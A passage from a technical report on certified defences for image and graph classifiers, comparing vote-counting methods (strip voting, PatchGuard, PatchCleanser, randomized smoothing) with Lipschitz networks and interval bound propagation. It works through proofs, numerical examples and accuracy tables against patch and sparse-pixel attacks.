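features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning is the same as for strips. A receptive field overlaps the patch if it starts at one of p + r − 1 positions, but the network has a feature only at every s-th position. In BagNet, s is 8. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the picture, therefore reaches at most 6 by 6 features, or 36 out of 676.

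Limiting the number of corrupted features does not give a guarantee by itself, because an ordinary BagNet averages the scores of all its features and nothing in the architecture limits how large a score can be. Suppose that each of the 640 features out of the patch's reach favours "stop" by two points, for a total of 1,280. The attacker wins if the other 36 each favour "speed limit" by 36 points, for a total of 1,296. Real patches do produce extremely large scores. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with patches covering 3% of the picture. The share of features that favoured a wrong label rose from 15% to 56%, but the network misclassified 99% of the pictures.

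One repair is to clip the scores. Clipped BagNet, a defence from 2020, replaces each score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. Each corrupted feature can then favour a wrong label by at most two points, so 36 corrupted features can favour it by at most 72 points. The defence certifies a picture if, for every position of the patch, the features the patch can't reach favour the true label by more than 72 points in total. In this example, an average lead of 0.12 points per feature is enough.

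PatchGuard deletes suspicious features instead. For each label, it sets negative scores to zero, removes the 6 by 6 window of features with the highest total score, and adds up the remaining scores. Suppose a wrong label's scores add up to T outside the attacked window, and the attacker makes them add up to E inside it. The attacked window is a candidate for removal, so the window that PatchGuard removes has a total of at least E. The label's final score is therefore at most T + E − E = T, however large the attacker makes E.

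The true label can lose its scores in two windows. The attacker can reduce its scores in one of them to zero, and PatchGuard then removes the highest-scoring window that remains. Suppose "stop" has a total score of 500, with no more than 60 in any window, and "speed limit" has a total of 200. After any attack, "stop" keeps at least 380 and "speed limit" has at most 200, so the certificate holds.

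Masking worked much better than clipping in Xiang and colleagues' tests on ImageNette. PatchGuard, which uses masking, and Clipped BagNet, which uses clipping, both classified about 95% of the unattacked pictures correctly. Against a patch covering 2% of the picture, PatchGuard certified 86.7% of the pictures and Clipped BagNet 60.9%. PatchGuard's network also had extra training with some features masked, but it still certified 83.8% without this training, so the aggregation method probably explains most of the difference.

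The proof fails if the removed window is smaller than the area the patch can affect, so the designer needs an upper limit on the patch size. Overestimating the size lowers certified accuracy only slightly. PatchGuard certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch when the window was sized for a 4.5% patch, compared with 89.0% when it was sized for the 1% patch.

Metzen and Yatsura train the network directly for certification. Their classifier, BagCert, gives each label a score of 0 or 1 at every position, so no position can dominate the total. The training loss falls as the true label's lead grows, until the lead reaches a chosen fraction M of the number of positions. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 leaves no useful slope for gradient descent, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

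Their strongest CIFAR-10 network has 1,024 positions, each with a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels. A 5 by 5 patch can affect 121 positions (11 by 11), so Levine and Feizi's rule requires a lead of more than 242. With M = 0.5, the training target is a lead of 512, which is about what the rule requires against a 10 by 10 patch. Without retraining, this network performed close to the best of their networks at every patch size tested. Certified training with bounds is less flexible about patch size. The designer of a structural defence still has to choose the receptive field, but needs the exact patch size only when counting the votes.

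### Covering the patch with masks

The need for small receptive fields weakens the claim that any network can be used. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues criticize earlier structural defences for relying on small receptive fields, because a network is less accurate when each feature depends on only a small part of the image. Their own defence hides only enough of the image to cover the patch and lets an ordinary classifier use the rest.

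The defender does not know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries a set of masks, at least one of which must cover the patch completely wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The nearest mask that starts at or before the patch's left edge starts at most s − 1 pixels before it, so a mask of this width still reaches the patch's right edge. For a 32-pixel patch on a picture 224 pixels wide, six masks in each direction are enough if they are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart, with the last one moved back to fit inside the picture. This gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

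Suppose an attacker has put a sticker on the stop sign. PatchCleanser classifies the 36 masked copies, and 34 come out as "speed limit", one as "yield" and one as "stop". A simple vote would give the wrong answer. PatchCleanser instead takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and classifies it again with every possible second mask. If the first mask on the "stop" copy covers the sticker, the second mask only hides another part of a clean picture, so all 36 results are "stop" and PatchCleanser outputs that label. The sticker is still visible in the "yield" copy, so one of the second masks covers it and changes the result to "stop". PatchCleanser rejects "yield" because the results disagree.

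The theorem behind this procedure, called double-masking, has one condition on the classifier. It must label the original, unattacked picture correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. Double-masking then returns the correct label for every patched version of the picture. The proof considers the three ways in which the procedure can end:

- All the copies with one mask agree. At least one mask covers the patch, and the condition guarantees that this copy gets the correct label. The agreed label must therefore be correct.
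- A label that disagrees with the majority passes the second round. One of the second masks covers the patch and produces the correct label. An incorrect label would conflict with this result, so it cannot pass.
- No disagreeing label passes, and the procedure outputs the majority label. If the majority label were wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch would disagree with it. That copy would keep the correct label under every second mask and would have passed the second round. The majority label must therefore be correct.

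Like the voting theorems, this one holds for any weights. To certify a labelled test picture, the verifier classifies it under every pair of masks, which means 666 combinations for 36 masks. All of them must give the correct label, whereas a voting certificate tolerates some wrong votes. The condition is demanding, but most of the picture stays visible each time. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double-masking to pictures with several correct labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified patch defences for single labels.

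### The objection that this is only counting

Levine and Feizi submitted their work on strips and blocks to NeurIPS. One reviewer saw no technical contribution in it and called both theorems "simple counting arguments". Levine and Feizi acknowledged that the method was technically simple, but replied that it outperformed the existing certified patch defence by a large margin on CIFAR-10 and was the first to work on ImageNet. They also quoted another reviewer, who had called the simplicity "perhaps a plus rather than a minus". The first reviewer still considered the paper a slight variation on earlier work, but the conference accepted it.

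This objection concerns the paper's novelty, and the same reviewer agreed that the argument was correct. A short proof helps users of a certificate because they can check it by hand.

The counting can also be complicated. Zhou and colleagues study classifiers that return several labels, such as a shopping app that lists the most likely products. In one of their examples, "panda" has nine votes, "dog" four and "cat" four. A patch can change three of the votes for "panda", which would leave it with six and could raise either "dog" or "cat" to seven. Earlier certificates compare "panda" with each rival separately, so they guarantee only that it stays in the top three. But the attacker can move only three votes and would need four to bring both rivals level with "panda", so it always stays in the top two. Zhou and colleagues' method, CostCert, makes this calculation without trying every way of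 distributing the votes.

A more serious weakness is that these counts treat every vote within reach as lost, even if no real sticker could change it. Metzen and Yatsura call their own limits on the corrupted scores "trivial" and suggest that interval bound propagation could tighten them. They kept the simple limits because these require no further runs of the network. Bound propagation could therefore improve a structural certificate, but the certificate would then depend on an analysis of the weights.

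### How much each vote should show

Since counting votes takes little computation, the main difficulty is finding a base classifier that is accurate enough on incomplete pictures. If each vote is based on less of the picture, an attacker can affect fewer votes, but more votes will be wrong even without an attack.

Levine and Feizi's experiments with randomized ablation on handwritten digits show both effects. With five visible pixels, an attack on eight pixels reaches only 5% of the votes, but the defence classifies just 32% of unattacked digits correctly. With 100 visible pixels, clean accuracy is 98.8%, but the same attack reaches 67% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote could not be certified against it. No certificate at this setting can cover more than five changed pixels, however good the base classifier is. The best median certificate was eight pixels, achieved with 40 or 45 visible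 pixels, and clean accuracy at 45 was 96.7%.

Receptive fields involve the same compromise. The table shows PatchGuard's results on ImageNette for a patch covering 2% of the picture, along with the number of features the patch can affect, calculated from the formula above.

| Receptive field | Features within reach | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 by 33 | 64 | 96.3% | 86.0% |
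| 17 by 17 | 36 | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| 9 by 9 | 25 | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Shrinking the receptive field from 33 to 17 pixels lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points and slightly raises certified accuracy. Shrinking it to 9 pixels lowers both, because the features become so unreliable that the patch's smaller reach no longer makes up for it.

Producing the votes differently may not change this compromise much. When Metzen and Yatsura certified BagCert with Levine and Feizi's rule, its combinations of clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 closely matched those of block voting, although the networks and training were very different. They suggest that both methods may already be close to the best results possible under that rule. If so, further progress must come from tighter rules, such as their check of each patch position, or from designs that do not rely on small views.

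PatchCleanser largely avoids the compromise by showing the classifier most of the picture, but it has to classify many masked copies. Using fewer masks requires larger ones, which make the classifier less accurate. *PatchCURE*, by Xiang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. The first part of the network has a small receptive field and runs once, so the patch corrupts only a limited number of intermediate features. The defence then applies double-masking to these features and runs only the rest of the network on each masked version. A designer can move the boundary between the two parts earlier, which usually gives higher clean and certified accuracy but requires more computation.

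## Randomized smoothing, Lipschitz networks and other mixed cases

Replacing the trained weights with arbitrary numbers distinguishes strip voting from interval arithmetic, but gives mixed results for some widely used certificates. On a third view, these cases show that structural certificates and bound propagation differ only in degree. Every certificate relies on both the classifier's design and the results of training, in proportions that vary by method.

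### Voting under Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to every colour value of a picture, have a base classifier label many noisy copies, and output the most common label. The noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label, and p₂ the share for the runner-up. No attack with an l2 norm below

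R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the output. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a Gaussian distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, or about 128 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "stop" and 10% "speed limit". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Within that limit, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 steps, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

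Like Levine and Feizi's theorems, this one holds for any base classifier. But this attacker may change every pixel in every copy, so the attack can affect every vote. The guarantee comes instead from the overlap between two distributions of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the attacked picture. If the attack shifts the picture by 0.5, the distributions still share 62% of their probability. No label's share of the votes can therefore change by more than 38 percentage points, so "stop" keeps at least 52%.

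This is the counting argument from randomized ablation, with shared probability in place of untouched votes. In the example, it certifies robustness up to a radius of 0.52. Cohen and colleagues reach 0.64 by working out which base classifier would do worst. The "stop" share can fall by the full 38 points only if the classifier votes "stop" on exactly the copies that the attack makes less likely, which are only 69% of the copies. A classifier that votes "stop" on 90% must also do so on some copies that the attack makes more likely, which reduces the loss. In the worst case, its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attack, and it still votes "stop" on 61% of the copies after a shift of 0.5. No verifier that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius than Cohen and colleagues' formula, because for any larger attack the majority vote would change for some base classifier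 with the same shares.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes this kind of guarantee to noise that need not be Gaussian. It combines a measure of distance between two noise distributions with a limit on that distance. The limit depends on the vote share and must hold for every base classifier.

As in randomized ablation, the verifier has to estimate the shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 more to set a lower bound on its share, with a 0.1% chance of error. If 90% of those copies are labeled "stop", sampling error lowers the certified radius only from 0.64 to about 0.63. Sampling error matters more for large radii. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the verifier cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example.

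Smoothing does not require randomness, however. Li and colleagues describe a method that uses a discrete noise distribution to give deterministic certificates against attacks with a limited l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. At an l1 limit of 2, it certified 51.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 48% for the best sampling-based method. On ImageNet it was slightly behind, with 45% against 48%.

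Smoothing can also use the network's weights. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near the input with a linear approximation and calculates how the noise passes through it. This speeds up certification almost tenfold, but makes the calculation depend on the specific network.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

The smoothing theorem can also be stated as a limit on how fast the output changes. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. Averaging a score between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives a 1/σ-Lipschitz function, whatever the base classifier. In the example, the converted share for "stop" is 1.28 and the Lipschitz constant is 2. To remove the majority, the attacker has to bring 1.28 down to zero, which requires moving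 the input by at least 1.28/2 = 0.64.

Lipschitz networks build such a limit into the network itself and need no noise. For l2 attacks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives a picture a score of 1.5 for "stop" and 0.9 for "speed limit". The certified radius is the gap between the scores divided by √2, which is 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. The gap is divided by √2 because an attack can change both scores at once. An attack of size 0.42 moves the list of scores by at most 0.42, so at worst it lowers "stop" by 0.3 and raises "speed limit" by 0.3, which only produces a tie. One run of the network gives both the answer and the certificate.

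Finding a useful Lipschitz constant L is difficult. Almost every standard network has a finite constant, and the product of its layers' constants gives a simple upper bound. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. For ReLU, it is 1. Computing this product is a very coarse form of bound propagation, because it passes a single number through each layer instead of a range for every neuron.

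The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant because different layers stretch different directions. For example, if one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, together they leave every distance unchanged. The true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about a million. Interval arithmetic loses precision in a similar way.

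Dividing each matrix by its largest stretch makes the product equal to 1, but the bound still exceeds the true constant. In the example, the first pair of layers would then shrink every distance to a quarter. The scores would also lie closer together, and the certificate would be four times smaller than the true constant allows.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they only rotate or reflect. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the short proof. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity, so for any two inputs x and y,

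‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, and a product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore exactly the Lipschitz constant of the matrix product, however many matrices there are, although the nonlinear operations between them can still shrink distances.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep matrices orthogonal during training:

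- A penalty in the loss pulls each matrix toward orthogonality. It may stop short, so the developer still has to measure the constants after training.
- A fixed formula turns freely chosen numbers into a matrix with a constant of at most 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- The training algorithm moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another, so the weights never leave the permitted set.

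With the formula, the theorem holds for any values of the trained parameters θ, but it no longer applies if arbitrary matrices replace the ones the formula produces. The result of the replacement test therefore depends on whether θ or the matrices count as the weights. With a penalty alone, the limit depends on how well training succeeded.

In *LipNeXt* (January 2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson use the third approach. They update each matrix by multiplying it by another that is very nearly orthogonal, and correct the accumulated error at the end of each epoch, or pass through the training data. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values) preserves all distances only if its window has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the grid and possibly change its sign, so LipNeXt has no learned convolutions. It mixes neighbouring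 positions by shifting some channels by one place, with orthogonal matrices before and after. Instead of ReLU, it takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz designs on ImageNet. Each pair gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

| Network | Parameters | l2 radius 36/255 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
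| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a point higher than BRONet trained with extra images, although its clean accuracy is almost five points higher. At radius 1, it clearly improves on LiResNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, because the larger radius requires a score margin of 1.41 and the smaller radius only 0.2. So developers have to choose the attack size before training, as they do in certified training with intervals.

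Smoothing still certifies more at radius 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, and Li and colleagues list 45% as the best certified accuracy by August 2022. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that smoothing needs thousands of runs per image. LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take one run.

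Lipschitz designs also restrict the architecture more than smoothing does. Standard transformer attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the same input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Design choices of this kind also affect ordinary bound propagation. Interval methods enclose the ball of allowed l2 changes in a box. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the corners of the box are 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that tight l2 verification had been limited to networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. An earlier method used ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes, but these fit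 badly when a weight matrix stretches some directions much more than others. The new method follows the tilted shapes that the matrices produce. On five small networks without Lipschitz training, it raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best previous methods. A verifier can therefore partly make up for the lack of Lipschitz training by analysing the weights more closely.

### Certificates for graphs and other linked predictions

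Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each layer passes messages between neighbouring nodes, so with two layers, a paper's label depends only on papers at most two links away. Those papers are the graph equivalent of a receptive field, and the two-link limit holds for any weights.

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, combine this limit with smoothing. Their attacker controls a few nodes and can change all of those nodes' features. The defence makes many copies of the graph, in each of which it randomly deletes links and hides the features of some nodes, and then takes a majority vote. An attack can change a vote only if a message from a corrupted node gets through. If Δ is the highest probability of this over all the nodes the attacker could choose, the label is safe when

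(share of the winner) − Δ > (share of the runner-up) + Δ.

This is the vote-margin condition again, with a probability in place of a count.

Suppose the defence deletes each link with a probability of 30% and hides each node with a probability of 20%. A message from a corrupted node two links away, with only one path to the target, gets through if both links survive and the node stays visible, so the probability Δ that it gets through is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 39.2%. With two possible labels, the winner then needs more than 89.2% of the votes to be certified. For a direct neighbour, Δ is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, and no vote can be certified when Δ is 50% or more.

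A verifier that treated the network as a black box could not count the deleted links as protection, because it could not establish that information travels only along links. It could rely only on hidden nodes, so Δ would be 0.8 at any distance. Scholten and colleagues call their certificates gray-box because they use the wiring of the network but not its weights. What they call white-box certificates apply only to very specific models and need a new derivation for each architecture. On Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset, the gray-box method took 17 seconds, while earlier smoothing certificates took up to 25 minutes and covered weaker attackers. The gray-box method requires access to the graph. An attacker who could add links could also create new paths for corrupted messages.

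*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) uses the same locality to certify many predictions together. Certifying each node separately overestimates the attacker, because it allows a different altered graph for every node. Suppose an attacker can make ten changes, and each of five nodes is certified against up to three changes in its own neighbourhood. The separate certificates guarantee none of the five predictions, because the attacker could make all ten changes in any one neighbourhood. But breaking a node takes at least four changes in its neighbourhood, so if the neighbourhoods do not overlap, the attacker can break at most two nodes, and at least three keep their labels.

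Real neighbourhoods overlap, so the verifier has to search for the most damaging way to divide the changes among the nodes. Schuchardt and colleagues write this as an optimization problem and relax it to a linear program, which is fast to solve and still gives a valid lower bound on the number of safe predictions. On Citeseer, a citation network, the certificate covered an average of 351 feature changes, up from 7.

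The certificate for each node can come from any method, including smoothing or bound propagation. The collective step is purely structural, but the result depends on the weights if the node certificates do. The same reasoning applies to image segmentation, where a network labels each pixel based on its receptive field, though Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method only on graphs. It would help less in segmentation networks whose receptive fields cover most of the image.

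### The vote theorem as interval arithmetic

The closest link between the two kinds of certificate is that Levine and Feizi's vote-margin theorem can be derived from interval arithmetic. The derivation below is original to this report.

We can write each strip's vote as one number per label, 1 for the label it votes for and 0 for all others. The classifier's last step adds these numbers, so it is a layer whose weights are all 1. We then fix a position for the sticker.

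If a strip does not overlap the sticker, the attacker cannot change any of its visible pixels. Those pixels have zero-width ranges, and interval arithmetic preserves zero width whatever the weights, so the strip's vote keeps its exact value. If a strip does overlap the sticker, each number in its vote gets the range from 0 to 1 without any calculation, since that range contains every possible vote.

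Let a be the number of overlapping strips, and let m(c) be the number of votes for label c among the other strips. Adding the ranges gives

m(c) ≤ votes for c after the attack ≤ m(c) + a.

Label c beats a rival c′ for certain if its lowest total is above the rival's highest total:

m(c) > m(c′) + a.

This is Metzen and Yatsura's rule, which checks each position of the patch separately. To get a rule that uses only the overall vote counts n(c) and n(c′), assume the worst about where the votes are. At most a of the votes for c come from overlapping strips, so m(c) is at least n(c) − a, while m(c′) is at most n(c′). The condition therefore holds whenever

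n(c) > n(c′) + 2a,

which is the vote-margin theorem without its rule for ties.

The earlier picture, with 23 votes for "stop" and nine for "speed limit", fails the condition of the vote-margin theorem. If the sticker overlaps six strips that voted "stop" and two that voted "speed limit", the interval is 17 to 25 votes for "stop" and 7 to 15 for "speed limit". These intervals do not overlap, so this sticker position is safe.

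For a single rival, the intervals add no error, because the same attacked vote can move from "stop" to "speed limit" and both worst cases can occur together. With several rivals, the familiar error returns, because the intervals allow one vote to count for two labels. CostCert, Zhou and colleagues' method for classifiers with several labels, removes this error by limiting the total number of votes the attacker can move.

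A strip-voting certificate is therefore bound propagation that starts at the last layer and gives every vote within the attacker's reach the full range from 0 to 1. Metzen and Yatsura's idea of tightening such limits with bound propagation means starting at an earlier layer. The verifier could propagate pixel ranges through the base classifier for the eight overlapping strips and find, for instance, that three of their votes cannot change, so that only five need the full range. A series of certificates is possible between pure counting and full bound propagation, which supports the view that the two differ in degree.

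The derivation does not cover every structural certificate. PatchGuard's proof requires the attacker's added score E to cancel when the defence removes the highest-scoring window. Plain interval arithmetic would treat the added and removed amounts as independent and give no useful bound, because E has no upper limit. Double-masking relies on a logical argument about agreement between predictions on masked copies of the image, and has no final sum to bound.

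### What remains of the distinction

These cases undermine the idea that structural and bound-propagation certificates need different kinds of proof. They also show that the definition of a structural certificate combines two properties that can occur separately: the designer knows the limit on the attacker's effect before training, and there is some evidence that the attacker cannot affect at all.

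| Certificate | Limit known before training | Some evidence out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | Yes | Yes |
| Message interception | Yes, for a known graph | Yes |
| Collective certificates | Depends on the node certificates | Yes |
| Gaussian smoothing | Yes | No |
| Lipschitz network, orthogonal by construction | Yes | No |
| Lipschitz network, trained with a penalty | No | No |
| Bound propagation on an ordinary network | No | No |

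In these mixed cases, the clearest remaining difference between structural and bound-propagation certificates is the source of the limit. Noise levels and orthogonal layers set the limit in advance, as strip widths do, so training determines only the margins. The penalty-trained network is a borderline case, because its designer aims for a particular limit but has to measure the result.

Untouched evidence, meaning votes that the attacker cannot affect, is a narrower property. It matters because the attacker can then change the pixels within reach by any amount without affecting those votes. Gaussian smoothing and Lipschitz networks have no such votes, so their guarantees weaken as the total change grows.

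## The same attack certified both ways: patches and changed pixels

Patch and sparse attacks leave most of a picture unchanged, and vote counting relies on this. Bound propagation also applies because pixel ranges can describe both attacks. Researchers have used both approaches to certify networks against both attacks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits. The main comparisons date from 2020, and both approaches have improved since, so the results don't show how current methods rank.

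### One box for each position

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches by extending interval bound propagation. As in the stop-sign example, the verifier passes one box of pixel ranges through the network for each position of the patch. A 5 by 5 patch needs 784 boxes on CIFAR-10 and 576 on MNIST, and whether the picture is certified depends on the worst gap among them.

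A patch lets each colour value it covers vary over the whole scale, while an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each value vary over only 16/255 of it. If a first-layer neuron reads a 3 by 3 pixel window that lies inside the patch, its interval is therefore about 16 times (255/16) as wide as under the l-infinity attack. But a 5 by 5 patch touches only 49 of the 1,024 windows in a CIFAR-10 picture, and the other neurons' intervals have zero width. So in a convolutional network, a patch gives the verifier a few extremely uncertain neurons, while the l-infinity attack gives it many slightly uncertain ones. For a neuron connected to every pixel, with weights all of the same size w, the l-infinity attack produces the wider interval, 193w compared with 75w for the patch (25 pixels with three colours each).

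Training on every position takes hundreds of interval calculations per picture in each pass through the data, so Chiang and colleagues tried training on a few positions chosen at random. They also tried guided training, in which a second network predicts the gap at each position and picks likely bad ones. The table shows averages over three small networks for a 5 by 5 patch.

| Positions used in training | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, GPU-hours |
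|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.4% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 24.1% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10 random | 49.6% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | 53.1% | 18.8% | 3.7 |

These shortcuts don't weaken the certificates, since the verifier still checks every position after training. They also make larger networks practical to train. Chiang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result, 30.3%, came from a wide five-layer convolutional network trained on 20 random positions per picture. Guided training reached 29.6% on the same network. Training that network on all positions would have taken about 15 days, which was beyond their budget.

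### Digits and photographs

Levine and Feizi compared their strip voting with these results. The table gives certified accuracy for a 5 by 5 patch, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| | Intervals | Strip voting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| Training on MNIST, GPU-hours | 33.6 | 1.0 |
| Training on CIFAR-10, GPU-hours | 15.4 | 2.5 |

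Levine and Feizi give the training time for intervals on MNIST as 8.4 GPU-hours, the figure in the summary of Chiang and colleagues' paper, but the detailed results in that paper average 33.6 GPU-hours. The 8.4 is probably elapsed time, because it is exactly a quarter of 33.6 and the training used four GPUs. The 60.4% certified accuracy is also an average over three networks. The best of them, a fully connected network that took 7.2 GPU-hours to train, reached 62.0% certified accuracy with 94.0% clean accuracy, so intervals did somewhat better on MNIST than the published comparison suggests.

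The ranking reverses between the two datasets, and dividing certified accuracy by clean accuracy helps to show why. On CIFAR-10, intervals certified 63% of the pictures they classified correctly, slightly less than strip voting's 69%. If the interval network had kept its 63% share but matched strip voting's clean accuracy, it would have certified about 53% of all pictures. This is a rough estimate, because a network that classifies more of the hard pictures correctly would probably certify a smaller share of the pictures it gets right. Most of the 27-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the clean accuracy lost in certified training.

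Even a perfect verifier could have added only about four points of certified accuracy in Chiang and colleagues' tests on smaller CIFAR-10 networks. Certified accuracy was 24.9%, and a real patch attack on 400 images left 29.1% correctly classified. Training for certification had cut clean accuracy from 66.5% for undefended networks to 33.9%.

On MNIST, both methods have high clean accuracy, but intervals certify 66% of images and strip voting certifies 54%. Small networks, which are easy to bound, work well on digits. Strip voting works poorly on them because much of each image is black. The best strips for digits were two pixels wide, so a 5 by 5 patch can affect six of the 28 strips, and a certificate needs a lead of at least 12 votes. An upright "1" with a stroke four pixels wide appears in only five strips. If the blank strips abstain, it gets at most five votes, too few for a certificate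 however good the base classifier is.

Levine and Feizi's tests of abstention support this explanation. Letting strips abstain or support several labels, instead of making each vote for exactly one, raised certified accuracy on their MNIST validation pictures from 22.2% to 53.2%. The same change on CIFAR-10 raised it only from 57.4% to 58.1%, since almost any strip of a photograph contains some information. Strip voting works best when evidence for the label is spread across the picture. The reversal is probably due more to this property of photographs, and to how hard they are for small networks, than to patches.

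### Changed pixels anywhere in the picture

A verifier cannot list every set of pixels that a sparse attack could change, because there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose just ten pixels in an image of a digit. Chiang and colleagues instead bound the first layer directly. If an attacker can change k pixels, each by at most 1, a first-layer neuron's value can move by at most the sum of the k largest absolute values among its weights. For a neuron with weights 5, −4, 2 and 1, changing two pixels can move the value by at most 9, compared with 12 if all four could change. They bound the later layers with ordinary intervals.

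This bound is fast but loose, because it applies the limit of k pixels to each neuron separately, so the attacker may change the ten worst pixels for one neuron and a different ten for the next. The bound is loosest for convolutional networks. A 3 by 3 window on a digit has only nine weights, so with a limit of ten pixels, the bound treats every window, and hence the whole picture, as under the attacker's control. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first layer's windows to 11 by 11 and 13 by 13 pixels for CIFAR-10, but against ten changed pixels, the bound still certified only 15.3% of the pictures for the best convolutional network, compared with 25.6% for a fully connected one.

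They compared the fully connected network with Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, which classifies copies of the image that each show a few scattered pixels, then takes a vote. Clean accuracy is again in brackets.

| Changed pixels | MNIST, intervals | MNIST, ablation | CIFAR-10, intervals | CIFAR-10, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% (98.4%) | 90.3% (96.7%) | 40.0% (48.4%) | 68.6% (78.3%) |
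| 4 | 90.8% (97.8%) | 79.1% (96.7%) | 31.2% (42.2%) | 61.3% (78.3%) |
| 10 | 86.8% (95.2%) | 29.2% (96.7%) | 25.6% (37.0%) | 45.0% (78.3%) |

The pattern matches the patch results, with intervals ahead on digits and votes ahead on photographs. Several differences between the experiments complicate it, though.

The two methods used different networks. The intervals were computed on a small fully connected network, while the ablation votes came from ResNet-18, a much more capable convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, this difference may account for ablation's entire lead at ten pixels. Intervals certified 69% of the pictures they classified correctly and ablation only 57%, but ablation classified more than twice as many correctly. Being able to use ResNet-18 is partly an advantage of randomized ablation itself, because its theorem holds for any base classifier, whereas intervals would probably have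 been too loose on a network that deep.

The settings also differ. Chiang and colleagues trained a separate interval network for each number of changed pixels. For ablation, they used the setting with the largest median certificate at all three attack sizes. On MNIST, that setting leaves 45 pixels visible in each copy. By the formula for Δ, the share of votes an attacker can affect, the winning label needs 71% of the votes against four changed pixels, 95% against ten, and more than 100% against 12. The fall to 29.2% therefore reflects a setting close to its limit. Fewer visible pixels would help at ten changes, but not enough to close the gap. The best median certificate that Levine and Feizi found at any setting was eight pixels, so none of their settings certified more than half of the digits against ten.

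Interval certificates also hold with certainty, while each ablation certificate has a 5% chance of error. But sampling lowers ablation's certified accuracy only slightly, because with 10,000 sampled copies the observed share of votes has to exceed the 95% threshold by about 0.4 percentage points.

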